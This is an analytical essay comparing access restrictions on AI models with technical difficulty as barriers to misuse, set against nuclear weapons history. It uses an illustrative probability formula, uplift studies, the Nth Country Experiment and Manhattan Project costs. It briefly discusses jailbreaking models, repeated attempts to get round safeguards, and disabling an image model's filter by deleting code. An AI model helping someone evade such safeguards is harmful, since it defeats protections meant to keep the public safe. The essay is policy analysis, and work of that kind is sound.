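# Is access or technical difficulty the main barrier to AI-enabled misuse? A comparison with nuclear weapons

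## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI-enabled misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse by intent, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Much of the current concern is about large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the two most commonly discussed harms.

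Several things can keep a person from causing a harm of that sort. One is technical difficulty, meaning the knowledge, skill, labour, equipment and material that an act needs when nobody is trying to prevent it. Another is an access restriction, which is any measure that keeps a person from using a model, or some capability of it, for a harmful purpose. The person may also not want to cause the harm. Which barrier is the main one matters in practice. Releasing a capable model without access restrictions makes the public less safe if those restrictions are the main barrier, but makes little difference if technical difficulty is.

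Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. Building a bomb requires fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) as well as a correct design, and producing that material takes an industrial effort. A cyberattack, by contrast, uses software against computers, and a capable model can write software, so an attacker with a model that will cooperate may already have most of what they need. On this view, the attacker's main remaining problem is to reach the model and get it to help.

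### From Joy's essay to the present argument

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and later its chief scientist, drew this contrast in the magazine *Wired* before today's AI models existed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that nuclear weapons had required, "at least for a time", rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale work. He argued that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the prospect knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

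Joy's nuclear barrier combines scarce material, which is a technical difficulty, with guarded information, which is closer to an access restriction because governments deliberately kept it secret. Even in the nuclear case, then, technical difficulty was never the only barrier, and the comparison with AI depends on what barriers remain once the information is no longer secret.

Readers easily confuse this worry with another of Joy's, that an organism or a tiny robot can copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Copying mainly affects how much damage an attack does, and has much less effect on who can mount it. Joy also thought out-of-control copying was a minor danger in computer networks by comparison, since at worst it would disable a machine or bring down a network. So he did not have cyberattacks in mind, though they are the easiest case for the modern argument.

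Five years later he returned to the point in a New York Times article with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Scientists had just reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and published its full genome online. Joy and Kurzweil called the publication foolish. They argued that making and releasing the virus from its genome would be easier than building a bomb from its design, because the virus needs no plutonium or enriched uranium. But they conceded, in the passage that Boing Boing (2005) reprinted, that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, if far from impossible. This claim is weaker than "knowledge alone" because it removes the need for rare material but not for laboratory work.

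People still make this comparison. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy's passage at length and applies it to language models in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The journalist Annie Jacobsen argues similarly in GZERO Media's *Bioweapons, AI, and the end of the world, with Annie Jacobsen* that nuclear weapons require tightly controlled materials, costly delivery systems and expertise, while the barriers to biological weapons can be far lower and AI could lower them further.

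Amodei's version differs from Joy's in ways that affect how to test it. Joy feared knowledge that anyone could look up, whereas Amodei fears a model that walks a person of average ability through a process over weeks or months and helps when a step goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. His version responds to the old objection that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain only by doing. Only experiments can settle whether conversation with a model can replace that skill.

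They also part over the remedy. Joy saw no way to guard ideas, which need no mining or refining and which anyone can copy, and he concluded that societies should give up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge altogether. Amodei wants developers to build the models and put restrictions on them, with legislation and better biological defences alongside. That option exists because a company can sell the use of a model without handing the model over. Joy's pessimism about copying returns in full, though, for any model that its developer lets the public download. (Amodei's company sells access to models that it does not let the public download, so his argument favours its own way of doing business. That does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to want outside evidence.)

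### Models, restrictions and measures of help

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between nodes in its network. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the developer's service or a partner's. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them.

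Access restrictions come in two forms, gated access and safeguards. Under gated access, a developer releases a model or a capability only to users it has vetted, such as security firms or known laboratories. Safeguards are measures applied to a model that is open to many users: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, monitoring for abuse, and imposing penalties such as closing an account. Anderljung and Hazell draw a similar line between limits on who may use a model and limits on what anyone may use it for, though they would count closing an account as a limit on who may use it.

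Both forms depend on the developer not releasing the model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell note that users with full access to a model could probably disable most such measures. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for example, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the other tools available, such as internet search. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares how well people with a model perform a task against a baseline, such as people with the internet but no AI.

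Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Whether technical difficulty would still be the main barrier after such an increase depends on the chance of success without a model. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a novice's chance is one in a thousand. Tripling it gives three in a thousand, and technical difficulty would still stop almost everyone who tries. If the chance were one in four, tripling it would give three in four, and technical difficulty would offer little protection.

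Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what was already possible without it. It is broader than uplift because it depends on how many people would do harm and how bad the result would be, as well as on what a person can do. A model that recites a page from a common textbook may give dangerous-sounding answers but add almost no marginal risk, because people can already find the textbook in a library. Large uplift may also add little marginal risk if the only people who benefit have no wish to do harm.

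Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people try to get harmful help from a model. Some red-teamers test what the model can do, and may switch off its safeguards, while others test how well the safeguards hold. A report of "dangerous output" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind of test produced it. A dangerous answer also does not show that the person reading it could carry it out.

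The value of AI help also depends on who receives it. A novice, a trained individual, an organised group and a state start with very different skills and resources, so help that greatly improves a novice's chances may be worthless to a state. A determined actor is someone of any skill level who intends serious harm and will spend months and money on it.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

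1. Nuclear weapons stay hard to make even for those who know how to make them.
2. For some other serious harms, a capable model supplies most of what an attacker lacks.
3. Access restrictions keep that help from attackers.
4. Enough people would attack if they could.

The claim is that access restrictions are the main barrier to AI-enabled misuse. Amodei comes close to making this claim about biology. He expects preventive safeguards to be the main defence until technology for detecting and treating outbreaks improves.

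The nuclear premise provides the contrast and also limits the claim, which doesn't cover harms that, like nuclear weapons, require scarce material. If premise 2 is false of some harm, technical difficulty remains the main barrier to it, and restricting the model would do little to prevent it. A failure of premise 3 would be more worrying, because attackers would already have the help, and the public would be relying on cyber or medical defences, the police, or a shortage of people who want to attack. Premise 4 concerns that shortage. If the shortage is real, few people would misuse a model for serious harm even if it were both powerful and easy to obtain.

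Premise 1 can be tested against the records of state weapons programmes, which show where the money and years went and whether builders with a sound design were held up by a lack of material. Joy's qualification "at least for a time" matters here, because a barrier that consists of industrial effort can shrink as industry improves.

Premise 2 needs separate evidence for each harm. Uplift trials are the most direct, because they compare people with and without a model. Red-teaming shows what a model can produce, and records of real attacks show what attackers have done with one. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an attacker usually has to combine what the AI provides with things it does not, which is a useful check on all three kinds of evidence. A design for a new toxin is a problem only if someone can make and distribute the toxin. The two also note that export controls connected with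 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, focus largely on the chemicals and their ingredients and much less on information about how to make them. Much of a cyberattack, by contrast, takes place on computers, where a model can do some of the work itself.

Some of the evidence people cite for premise 2 is weaker than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That uncertainty justifies caution, but it does not demonstrate uplift or show how far a novice would get.

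The evidence for premise 3 comes from attempts to break safeguards, cases in which attackers used a closed model despite its safeguards, and comparisons with the capabilities of open-weight models. If an attacker can download an equally useful model, a refusal from the closed one only inconveniences them. Amodei concedes that users can jailbreak every model, meaning they can trick it into giving help it would normally refuse, which is why Anthropic adds a separate filter for answers related to biological weapons.

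Bengio and colleagues find growing evidence, much of it from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. An attack in which the model provided valuable help supports premise 2 but counts against premise 3, because the restrictions did not stop the attacker from getting that help. The companies' evidence is also skewed toward misuse of their own services, since they cannot monitor models that people run at home.

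Premise 4 has to be judged from past attacks, failed plots and what investigators learned about the people behind them, because no test of a model can establish it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own case is the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors attempt. How many people count as "enough" depends on the harm. Cyber extortion becomes a large problem only when many criminals take it up, while a single release of a contagious agent could be a catastrophe.

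## How to tell which barrier matters most

Someone who sets out to do serious harm usually faces several barriers at once. One way to compare them is to ask how much the attacker's chance of success would rise if a single barrier were removed and the rest stayed in place. The main barrier is the one whose removal would raise that chance the most.

The test works only if people can tell the barriers apart. Knowledge is whatever written instructions can convey, such as a design or a known flaw in a piece of software. Skill is the ability to carry out the instructions, and includes tacit knowledge. Labour is the work that remains for someone who has both knowledge and skill. Material includes ingredients, equipment and premises. These four barriers make up technical difficulty. Access to a helpful model is a separate barrier. So is detection, which means that the police, an intelligence service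 or a suspicious supplier stops an attempt before it succeeds.

A model can supply knowledge, may replace some skill, and can do much of the labour when the work takes place on a computer. It cannot supply material, though it might advise on how to get it. The word "access" can refer to either the model or the material. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on conversations with laboratory professionals, lists access among the factors that keep biological weapons rare, but it means access to laboratory facilities. Those facilities count as material, and restricting a model does not affect access to them.

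### The chance of success with and without a model

A short formula combines most of these barriers:

p = m × [a·k1 + (1 − a)·k0]

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, m is the chance that the attacker gets the material and equipment, and a is the chance that the attacker gets a model that will help, either by passing the developer's vetting or by getting round the safeguards. The attacker's chance of completing the technical work is k1 with such a model and k0 without one. The bracket is the average of k1 and k0, weighted by the chances of having and lacking the model.

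Removing the access restriction means setting a to 1, which leaves p = m × k1. The chance of success therefore rises by m × (1 − a) × (k1 − k0). If any of these three factors is close to zero, lifting the restriction changes little. The argument's premises are that m is tiny for a nuclear weapon, that k1 is far above k0 for some other harms, and that a is small. The formula does not include the number of people who would try, because p is the chance of success for someone who is already trying.

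The value of k0 depends on what else the attacker can use. If a restricted model refuses and the attacker turns to a free one that is nearly as good, k0 has to include the free model's help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline of this kind, which is often hard to establish. A trial that compares a model with internet search can show that AI helps, but it may overstate what restricting that one model would achieve.

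The three cases below use invented numbers to illustrate the formula. In each, one attacker in twenty gets a model that will help, so a = 0.05.

| Case | m | k1 | k0 | Chance with the restriction | Chance without it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.9 | 14 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.009 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0000315 | 0.00006 | 1.9 |

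In the cyber case every attacker has a computer, so material is no obstacle. The 5% of attackers who get the model's help succeed 90% of the time, and the other 95% succeed 2% of the time. Successful attacks with the model's help therefore make up 4.5% of all attempts (0.05 × 0.9), and successful attacks without it make up 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02). About 70% of successful attacks come from people who got round the restriction, even though the restriction is preventing most of the harm. Finding that most successful attacks were AI-assisted would not by itself show that restrictions had failed.

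In the biology case, the model triples the chance of completing the technical work, but only from 1% to 3%, and most attackers still fail to get the equipment. The nuclear attacker is competent without help but has only a one in ten thousand chance of getting the material.

Nobody knows the true values well. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used past cases, interviews and forecasts to estimate the six terms of a model of a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic. The 90% range for the current yearly chance of such an epidemic still runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold spread. For AI catastrophes, analysts cannot yet even list all the events that would need a probability, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025).

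Even when its inputs are uncertain, a formula can show which of them a conclusion depends on. If k1 in the biology case were 0.3 instead of 0.03, lifting the restriction would raise the chance of success 12-fold, from about 0.7% to 9%. So whether biology resembles the cyber case or the nuclear one depends heavily on how much laboratory skill a model can replace.

The formula leaves out detection. It could be included by multiplying p by (1 − d), where d is the chance that someone stops the attempt in time, but d depends on the other terms. A project that takes many people, a lot of equipment and several years gives investigators more to notice. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that any programme able to develop a new biological agent of very high consequence would leave a large footprint, so it favours intelligence gathering over controls on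 the many people who work with biotechnology. Technical difficulty therefore makes attempts both more likely to fail and easier to detect. Righetti lists help with avoiding detection among the things that future systems might offer, so a model could also make attempts harder to detect.

### Why access and difficulty are not rivals

The same invented numbers allow the test to run on the other barriers. Removing the material barrier means setting m to 1. Removing the difficulty of the technical work means setting both k1 and k0 to 1, so that anyone with the material succeeds. The chance of success then rises by these factors:

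| Case | Access restriction removed | Material barrier removed | Technical work made certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| Biology | 2.7 | 3.3 | 91 |
| Nuclear | 1.9 | 10,000 | 3.2 |

As expected, material is by far the largest barrier in the nuclear case. In the biology case, technical work is the largest. The cyber result fits less well with the claim that access is the main barrier, because technical work comes out slightly ahead of the restriction on access, by 16 to 14.

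An access restriction can never matter more than the difficulty of the technical work, because it only denies the attacker help with that work. If an attack were easy for everyone, k0 would be as high as k1, and withholding the model would protect nobody. Framing the question as "access rather than difficulty" is therefore misleading. In the cyber case, the work is difficult, but it stays difficult mainly because attackers cannot use the model.

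The claim about access makes more sense in a weaker form, that lifting the restriction would by itself take an attacker most of the way to success. The rise in p divided by 1 − p, with p taken before the restriction is lifted, gives the share of the remaining distance to certain success that lifting it covers. This share is about 89% in the cyber case, 0.6% in the biology case and 0.003% in the nuclear case. By this standard, access is the main barrier only in the cyber case.

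The factor alone cannot show which barrier matters most, because m cancels out of it. Suppose shops sold fissile material and m were 1 in the nuclear case. Lifting the restriction would still multiply the chance of success by 1.9, but it would now raise the chance from about 32% to 60%, covering about 42% of the distance to certain success. The factor is the same whether almost nobody can build a bomb or a third of those who try succeed.

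But the share alone can make a serious change look trivial. In the biology case, lifting the restriction would raise the number of successes per thousand attempts from about three to about nine. Anyone responsible for preventing a catastrophe would care about the extra six, so an honest account includes both the share and the number of successes.

The share of attackers who get the model's help despite the restriction, a, also limits what lifting the restriction can do. If a is 0.05, lifting it can never raise the chance of success by more than a factor of 20, however useful the model is, because one attacker in twenty already has its help. If half of all attackers got help despite the safeguards, the cyber attacker's chance would already be 46%, and lifting the restriction would not quite double it. Access can therefore be the main barrier only if the model is useful and the restriction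 is effective.

### Easy nukes

A thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is a good test of the definition because it keeps the destructive power of a nuclear weapon but removes the difficulty of making one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found an easy way to set one off, by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

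Anyone can get glass, metal and a battery, so m is 1. But on the day of the discovery only Szilard knows the trick, so k0 is close to zero for everyone else. A hypothetical language model that knew the trick would raise their chance of success almost to 1. Withholding that model would be the main barrier, as the test correctly indicates.

Bostrom argues that the secret would not last. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to explain why, which would spread the idea further. If the government banned nuclear research, the physicists it shut out would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own, and before long any inventive science student could do so. In the formula, k0 rises until it equals k1. The restriction on the model then protects no one, even though nobody has lifted or bypassed it. The remaining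 defenses are confiscating glass and batteries and watching everyone closely, which Bostrom describes as the optimistic outcome.

The test thus rightly gives different answers for the same weapon at different dates. A restriction is useful only to the extent that the restricted help is better than what people can find elsewhere, and that gap can close. How fast it closes depends on the kind of help. Szilard's trick can be explained in a sentence, so a single leak is enough to reveal it. An attacker who needs months of troubleshooting from a model on a company's servers has to keep using the model, which gives the company many chances to notice.

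Bostrom's variations on the story also show that risk depends on the harm from one success, not only on the chance of success. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would probably survive in that world, although a well-resourced terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release in the same time, he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, even though the technical difficulty is equal.

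None of this is evidence that the world is heading towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or similar means were making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He also warned against basing policy on extreme cases. Hanson has a point about forecasting, but a definition should hold even in extreme cases, as this one does.

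### Why the answer changes with the attacker

Every term in the formula depends on who is attacking. Righetti sorts possible biological attackers into five tiers. The lowest is one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree, and the next is one to five people with relevant doctorates. Both have budgets of $10,000 to $1 million. The other three tiers are groups of increasing size and skill, up to a world-class team that spends $100 million to $10 billion and probably has state backing. Higher tiers have a higher m, because they can buy more equipment, and a higher k0, because they can hire people who already know how to do the work.

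A novice has more to learn from a model than a state does, but may lack so much that even good advice isn't enough to succeed. The person who gains the most can be someone in between, such as a trained individual who has the equipment and most of the skill but keeps getting stuck on one part of the work.

Which attackers gain most also depends on the measure. In one of Righetti's scenarios, a future model coaches people through laboratory work and planning. This raises the share of people able to do the laboratory work from about 20% to 40% among biology PhDs, and from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The share grows by a larger factor among the bachelor's degree holders, but by twice as many percentage points among the PhDs. These figures are judgements about a hypothetical model.

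The chance of getting help, a, also varies between actors. If each attempt to get round a model's safeguards has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a determined actor who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a developer can close an account or fix a weakness, but persistence still raises a. For a state that trains its own capable models, a is 1 whatever any company decides.

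Averaging over different attackers can therefore produce badly wrong answers. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred belongs to an expert group that is sure to get the material and complete the work, while the other ninety-nine can do neither. The true success rate is one in a hundred, but multiplying the average chance of getting the material by the average chance of completing the work gives one in ten thousand. The calculation is wrong because the same people have both advantages. Working out p separately for each type of attacker avoids this error.

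Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated when they assess a model before release, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Stating these would let a reader see, for example, that a trial on students reveals little about an organised group. The choice of attacker also affects what assessors look for. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by Al Mauroni, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

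### How small aids add up

The formula treats the technical work as a single step, but a serious attack usually takes many, and failure at any of them can end it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the work is the product of the chances of completing each step. With six steps that each have a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is about 1.6%. If a model raises each step's chance to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 4.7%, three times as high, although no step became much easier.

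In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain of this sort to ask whether the greater biological danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with many. They assumed that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near certainty, and that power is distributed by a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. Under these assumptions, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the likely source.

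An example with invented numbers shows why. A strong actor with a 90% chance of passing each step has a 53% chance of completing six steps and a 73% chance of completing three. A weak actor with a 10% chance of passing each step has a one in a million chance of completing six steps and a one in a thousand chance of completing three. Halving the number of steps therefore multiplies the strong actor's chance of success by about 1.4 and the weak actor's by a thousand. If ten thousand weak actors try for every strong one, there will be an average of 0.01 weak successes per strong actor's attempt with six steps, and ten with three.

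In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply this result to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. They judge that it could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack, and argue that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. They contrast this with a view they attribute to Peppin and colleagues, that a tool adds real risk only if it can affect the whole chain by itself. The arithmetic supports Qureshi and colleagues on the principle, since the gains from easing separate steps multiply. But easing a step is equivalent to removing it only if success at that step becomes nearly certain, and they judge only whether ESM3 could help at each step, not how much.

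The argument is weaker still when the steps differ in difficulty. Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step then mainly limits an actor. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success and a sixth has a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of completing all six is about one in 32,000. A model that made the five easier steps certain would multiply that chance by 32, but the attacker would still fail 999 times in a thousand.

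Montague believes biology works like this. He argues that one step in developing a new high-consequence agent is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, that neither biotechnology nor AI does much to ease it, and that only well-resourced actors could manage it. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed with this general picture. They knew of no single step that would block every attempt at epidemic terrorism, and described layers of protection where removing several at once multiplies the effect. The two sides may partly be talking about different attacks. Montague reasons from general principles to a conclusion about new agents, whereas Righetti's lone attacker might also use a known one. The hardest step may differ between new and known agents.

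## What makes a nuclear weapon hard to build

To build and use a nuclear weapon, someone has to design it, obtain fissile material, engineer a working device from the two, and deliver it to a target. Information helps with all four steps, but only the design consists almost entirely of information. Premise 1, that a nuclear weapon stays hard to make for people who know how, therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies outside the design.

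*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means increasing its share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, had cost the United States about $2 billion by 1945, or more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars, according to the US National Park Service. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending by site through the end of 1945.

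| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the weapons | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the plutonium reactors | 27 | 1% |
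| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein concludes from these figures that about 80% of the money went on the plants that produced fissile material. The three enrichment plants and Hanford account for 74%, and Oak Ridge's headquarters and shared utilities bring the figure to 82%. Nearly three-quarters of the whole budget went on building plants, and the rest on running them. Wellerstein thinks Germany failed to get a bomb because its programme never came close to industrial production, although its scientists were not too far behind in their understanding. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

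Spending is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The Manhattan Project was rushed by the war and pursued several ways of making fissile material at once, including some that proved unnecessary. A later programme could skip those. Los Alamos's design work accounted for only 4% of the spending, but that is still about $1.2 billion in 2012 dollars by Wellerstein's conversion, far more than any small group could afford.

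Delivery hardly appears in these accounts, because the United States already had a heavy bomber. Brookings puts the air force's programme to adapt 46 aircraft, train their crews and support them at $76 million in 1996 money, about an eleventh of what Los Alamos cost. Delivery is much harder for a state that wants a warhead small enough for a missile than for someone content to use an aeroplane or a truck.

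### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries would get the bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, set out to learn how far a country could get using public information. Its Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next nuclear state, ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

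The participants were physicists with new doctorates and no background in weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid all classified information. The committee overseeing them communicated only in writing so that its members' facial expressions could not give hints.

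By December 1966, after about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a final design for a plutonium weapon. It reportedly had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, which would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck but not on a missile. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the lab, told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and wrote that they could have finished the other much sooner.

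An appendix to their report estimated what the imaginary country would have to spend, beyond the design, on a complex that could produce five to ten weapons a year. The major expense was plutonium production. The plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and they would employ several hundred people, compared with the three who had worked on the design.

The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that, even in 1967, secrecy could not stop a state with a few capable physicists from designing a nuclear weapon. A language model that explained weapon design would save such physicists perhaps a couple of years on design, which is the cheapest part of the project. It would save a novice more time, but the novice would still need to obtain plutonium.

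The Nth Country Experiment is weaker evidence of what people in general could do than of what its three physicists could do. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American PhD physicists and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research. Nobody built the device they designed, so they never had to machine plutonium, make precise explosives or find out why a component kept failing. The assessment of their design rests on the judgement of weapons experts, which outsiders cannot check because the Department of Energy has blacked out most of the technical content.

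### Skill that blueprints leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, and that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, later builders would have to do something like reinvent it. The Manhattan Project's own physicists underestimated the practical problems. In a newspaper summary of their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

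MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is the Soviet Union. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that making plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, so we cannot tell from the Soviet delay how much of it was due to a lack of skill and how much to a lack of material.

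*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Dennis in a CIA journal, describes a case in which material was no obstacle. When the United States opened its second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests still fizzled. One explosion failed to bring down the tower that held the device. However, Livermore was testing new designs and materials, as Dennis says, so the failures reveal little about how hard it is to copy an old design.

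Pakistan is a better, though imperfect, test of whether access is the main barrier. According to news reports that Dennis treats with caution, China gave it blueprints for a proven bomb design in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. If the reports are right, Pakistani engineers had both the design and the material but still had to learn how to build a weapon, and Dennis judges that the gift barely sped up their programme.

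Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme down without stopping it. Early attempts fail more often, costs rise, and the work takes longer, which gives other governments time to notice and respond.

The programmes that stalled did so mostly at the stage of making fissile material. Iraq bought key equipment abroad but needed time to learn to run it, and by its defeat in 1991 it had not produced enough fissile material for one bomb. A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran an illicit supply network, reportedly promised Libya a complete system for making weapons, but Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in Libya could have used it. Material is hard to make partly because enrichment plants need skilled people to build them and keep them working. AI might supply some of that skill, a possibility that the slogan "advice is not uranium" tends to obscure.

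### Could a group finish a weapon from stolen material?

A group that stole fissile material would not need plants to produce it. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group. But they think such a group might build a crude device from public information, which makes access to material the main bottleneck. Selden, who later made a career in weapons development, believed a terrorist group could do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

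Frank told audiences at his briefings that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to pass on. Dennis points out that newcomers need practical skill in several related fields, such as metallurgy and detonation, before they can start learning the skills specific to bombs.

Yet MacKenzie and Spinardi, who have done most to establish the importance of tacit knowledge, do not take the sceptical side here. They write that nothing in their research rules out a crude device put together "reasonably quickly" by people willing to take short cuts, and they say that South Africa's programme did this to some extent. (South Africa was a state, so it is a limited guide to what a terrorist cell could do.)

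Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A government usually wants reliable weapons that its forces can carry and its factories can reproduce. A terrorist group might accept a heavy, low-yield device that works once, and skill matters less at that lower standard. But a group with one stolen batch of material could not try again after a failed test, whereas states learned a good deal from theirs. No public case settles the question, because no known group has had enough material to try.

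If Case Lackner and Kara are right, the people guarding the uranium are a bigger obstacle to a capable group than the difficulty of making a bomb.

### How much of the barrier is deliberate

Governments use guards, inspections and export controls to keep people away from uranium and plutonium, so these count as access restrictions, like those on an AI model, rather than as technical difficulty. The chance of getting the material, m in the earlier formula, reflects both how difficult it is to make and how much effort goes into restricting access to it.

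For a terrorist group, the security around existing weapons-usable material probably matters more at the margin than the difficulty of making it. Case Lackner and Kara describe the armed guards, fortified barriers and cyber security at the facilities that hold this material. These protections are valuable only because the material is so hard to make. Guarding uranium would achieve nothing in Bostrom's hypothetical world of easy nukes, where glass and a battery are enough to make a weapon.

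States face a different set of measures. Carl Robichaud, who leads grant-making on nuclear weapons at the philanthropic adviser Longview, traces them in the magazine Asterisk. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb agree not to acquire it and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries drew up a list of items they would export only under inspection. The United Nations later imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

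American law also restricts the design. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain weapons information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person never saw classified material. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later a court temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before.

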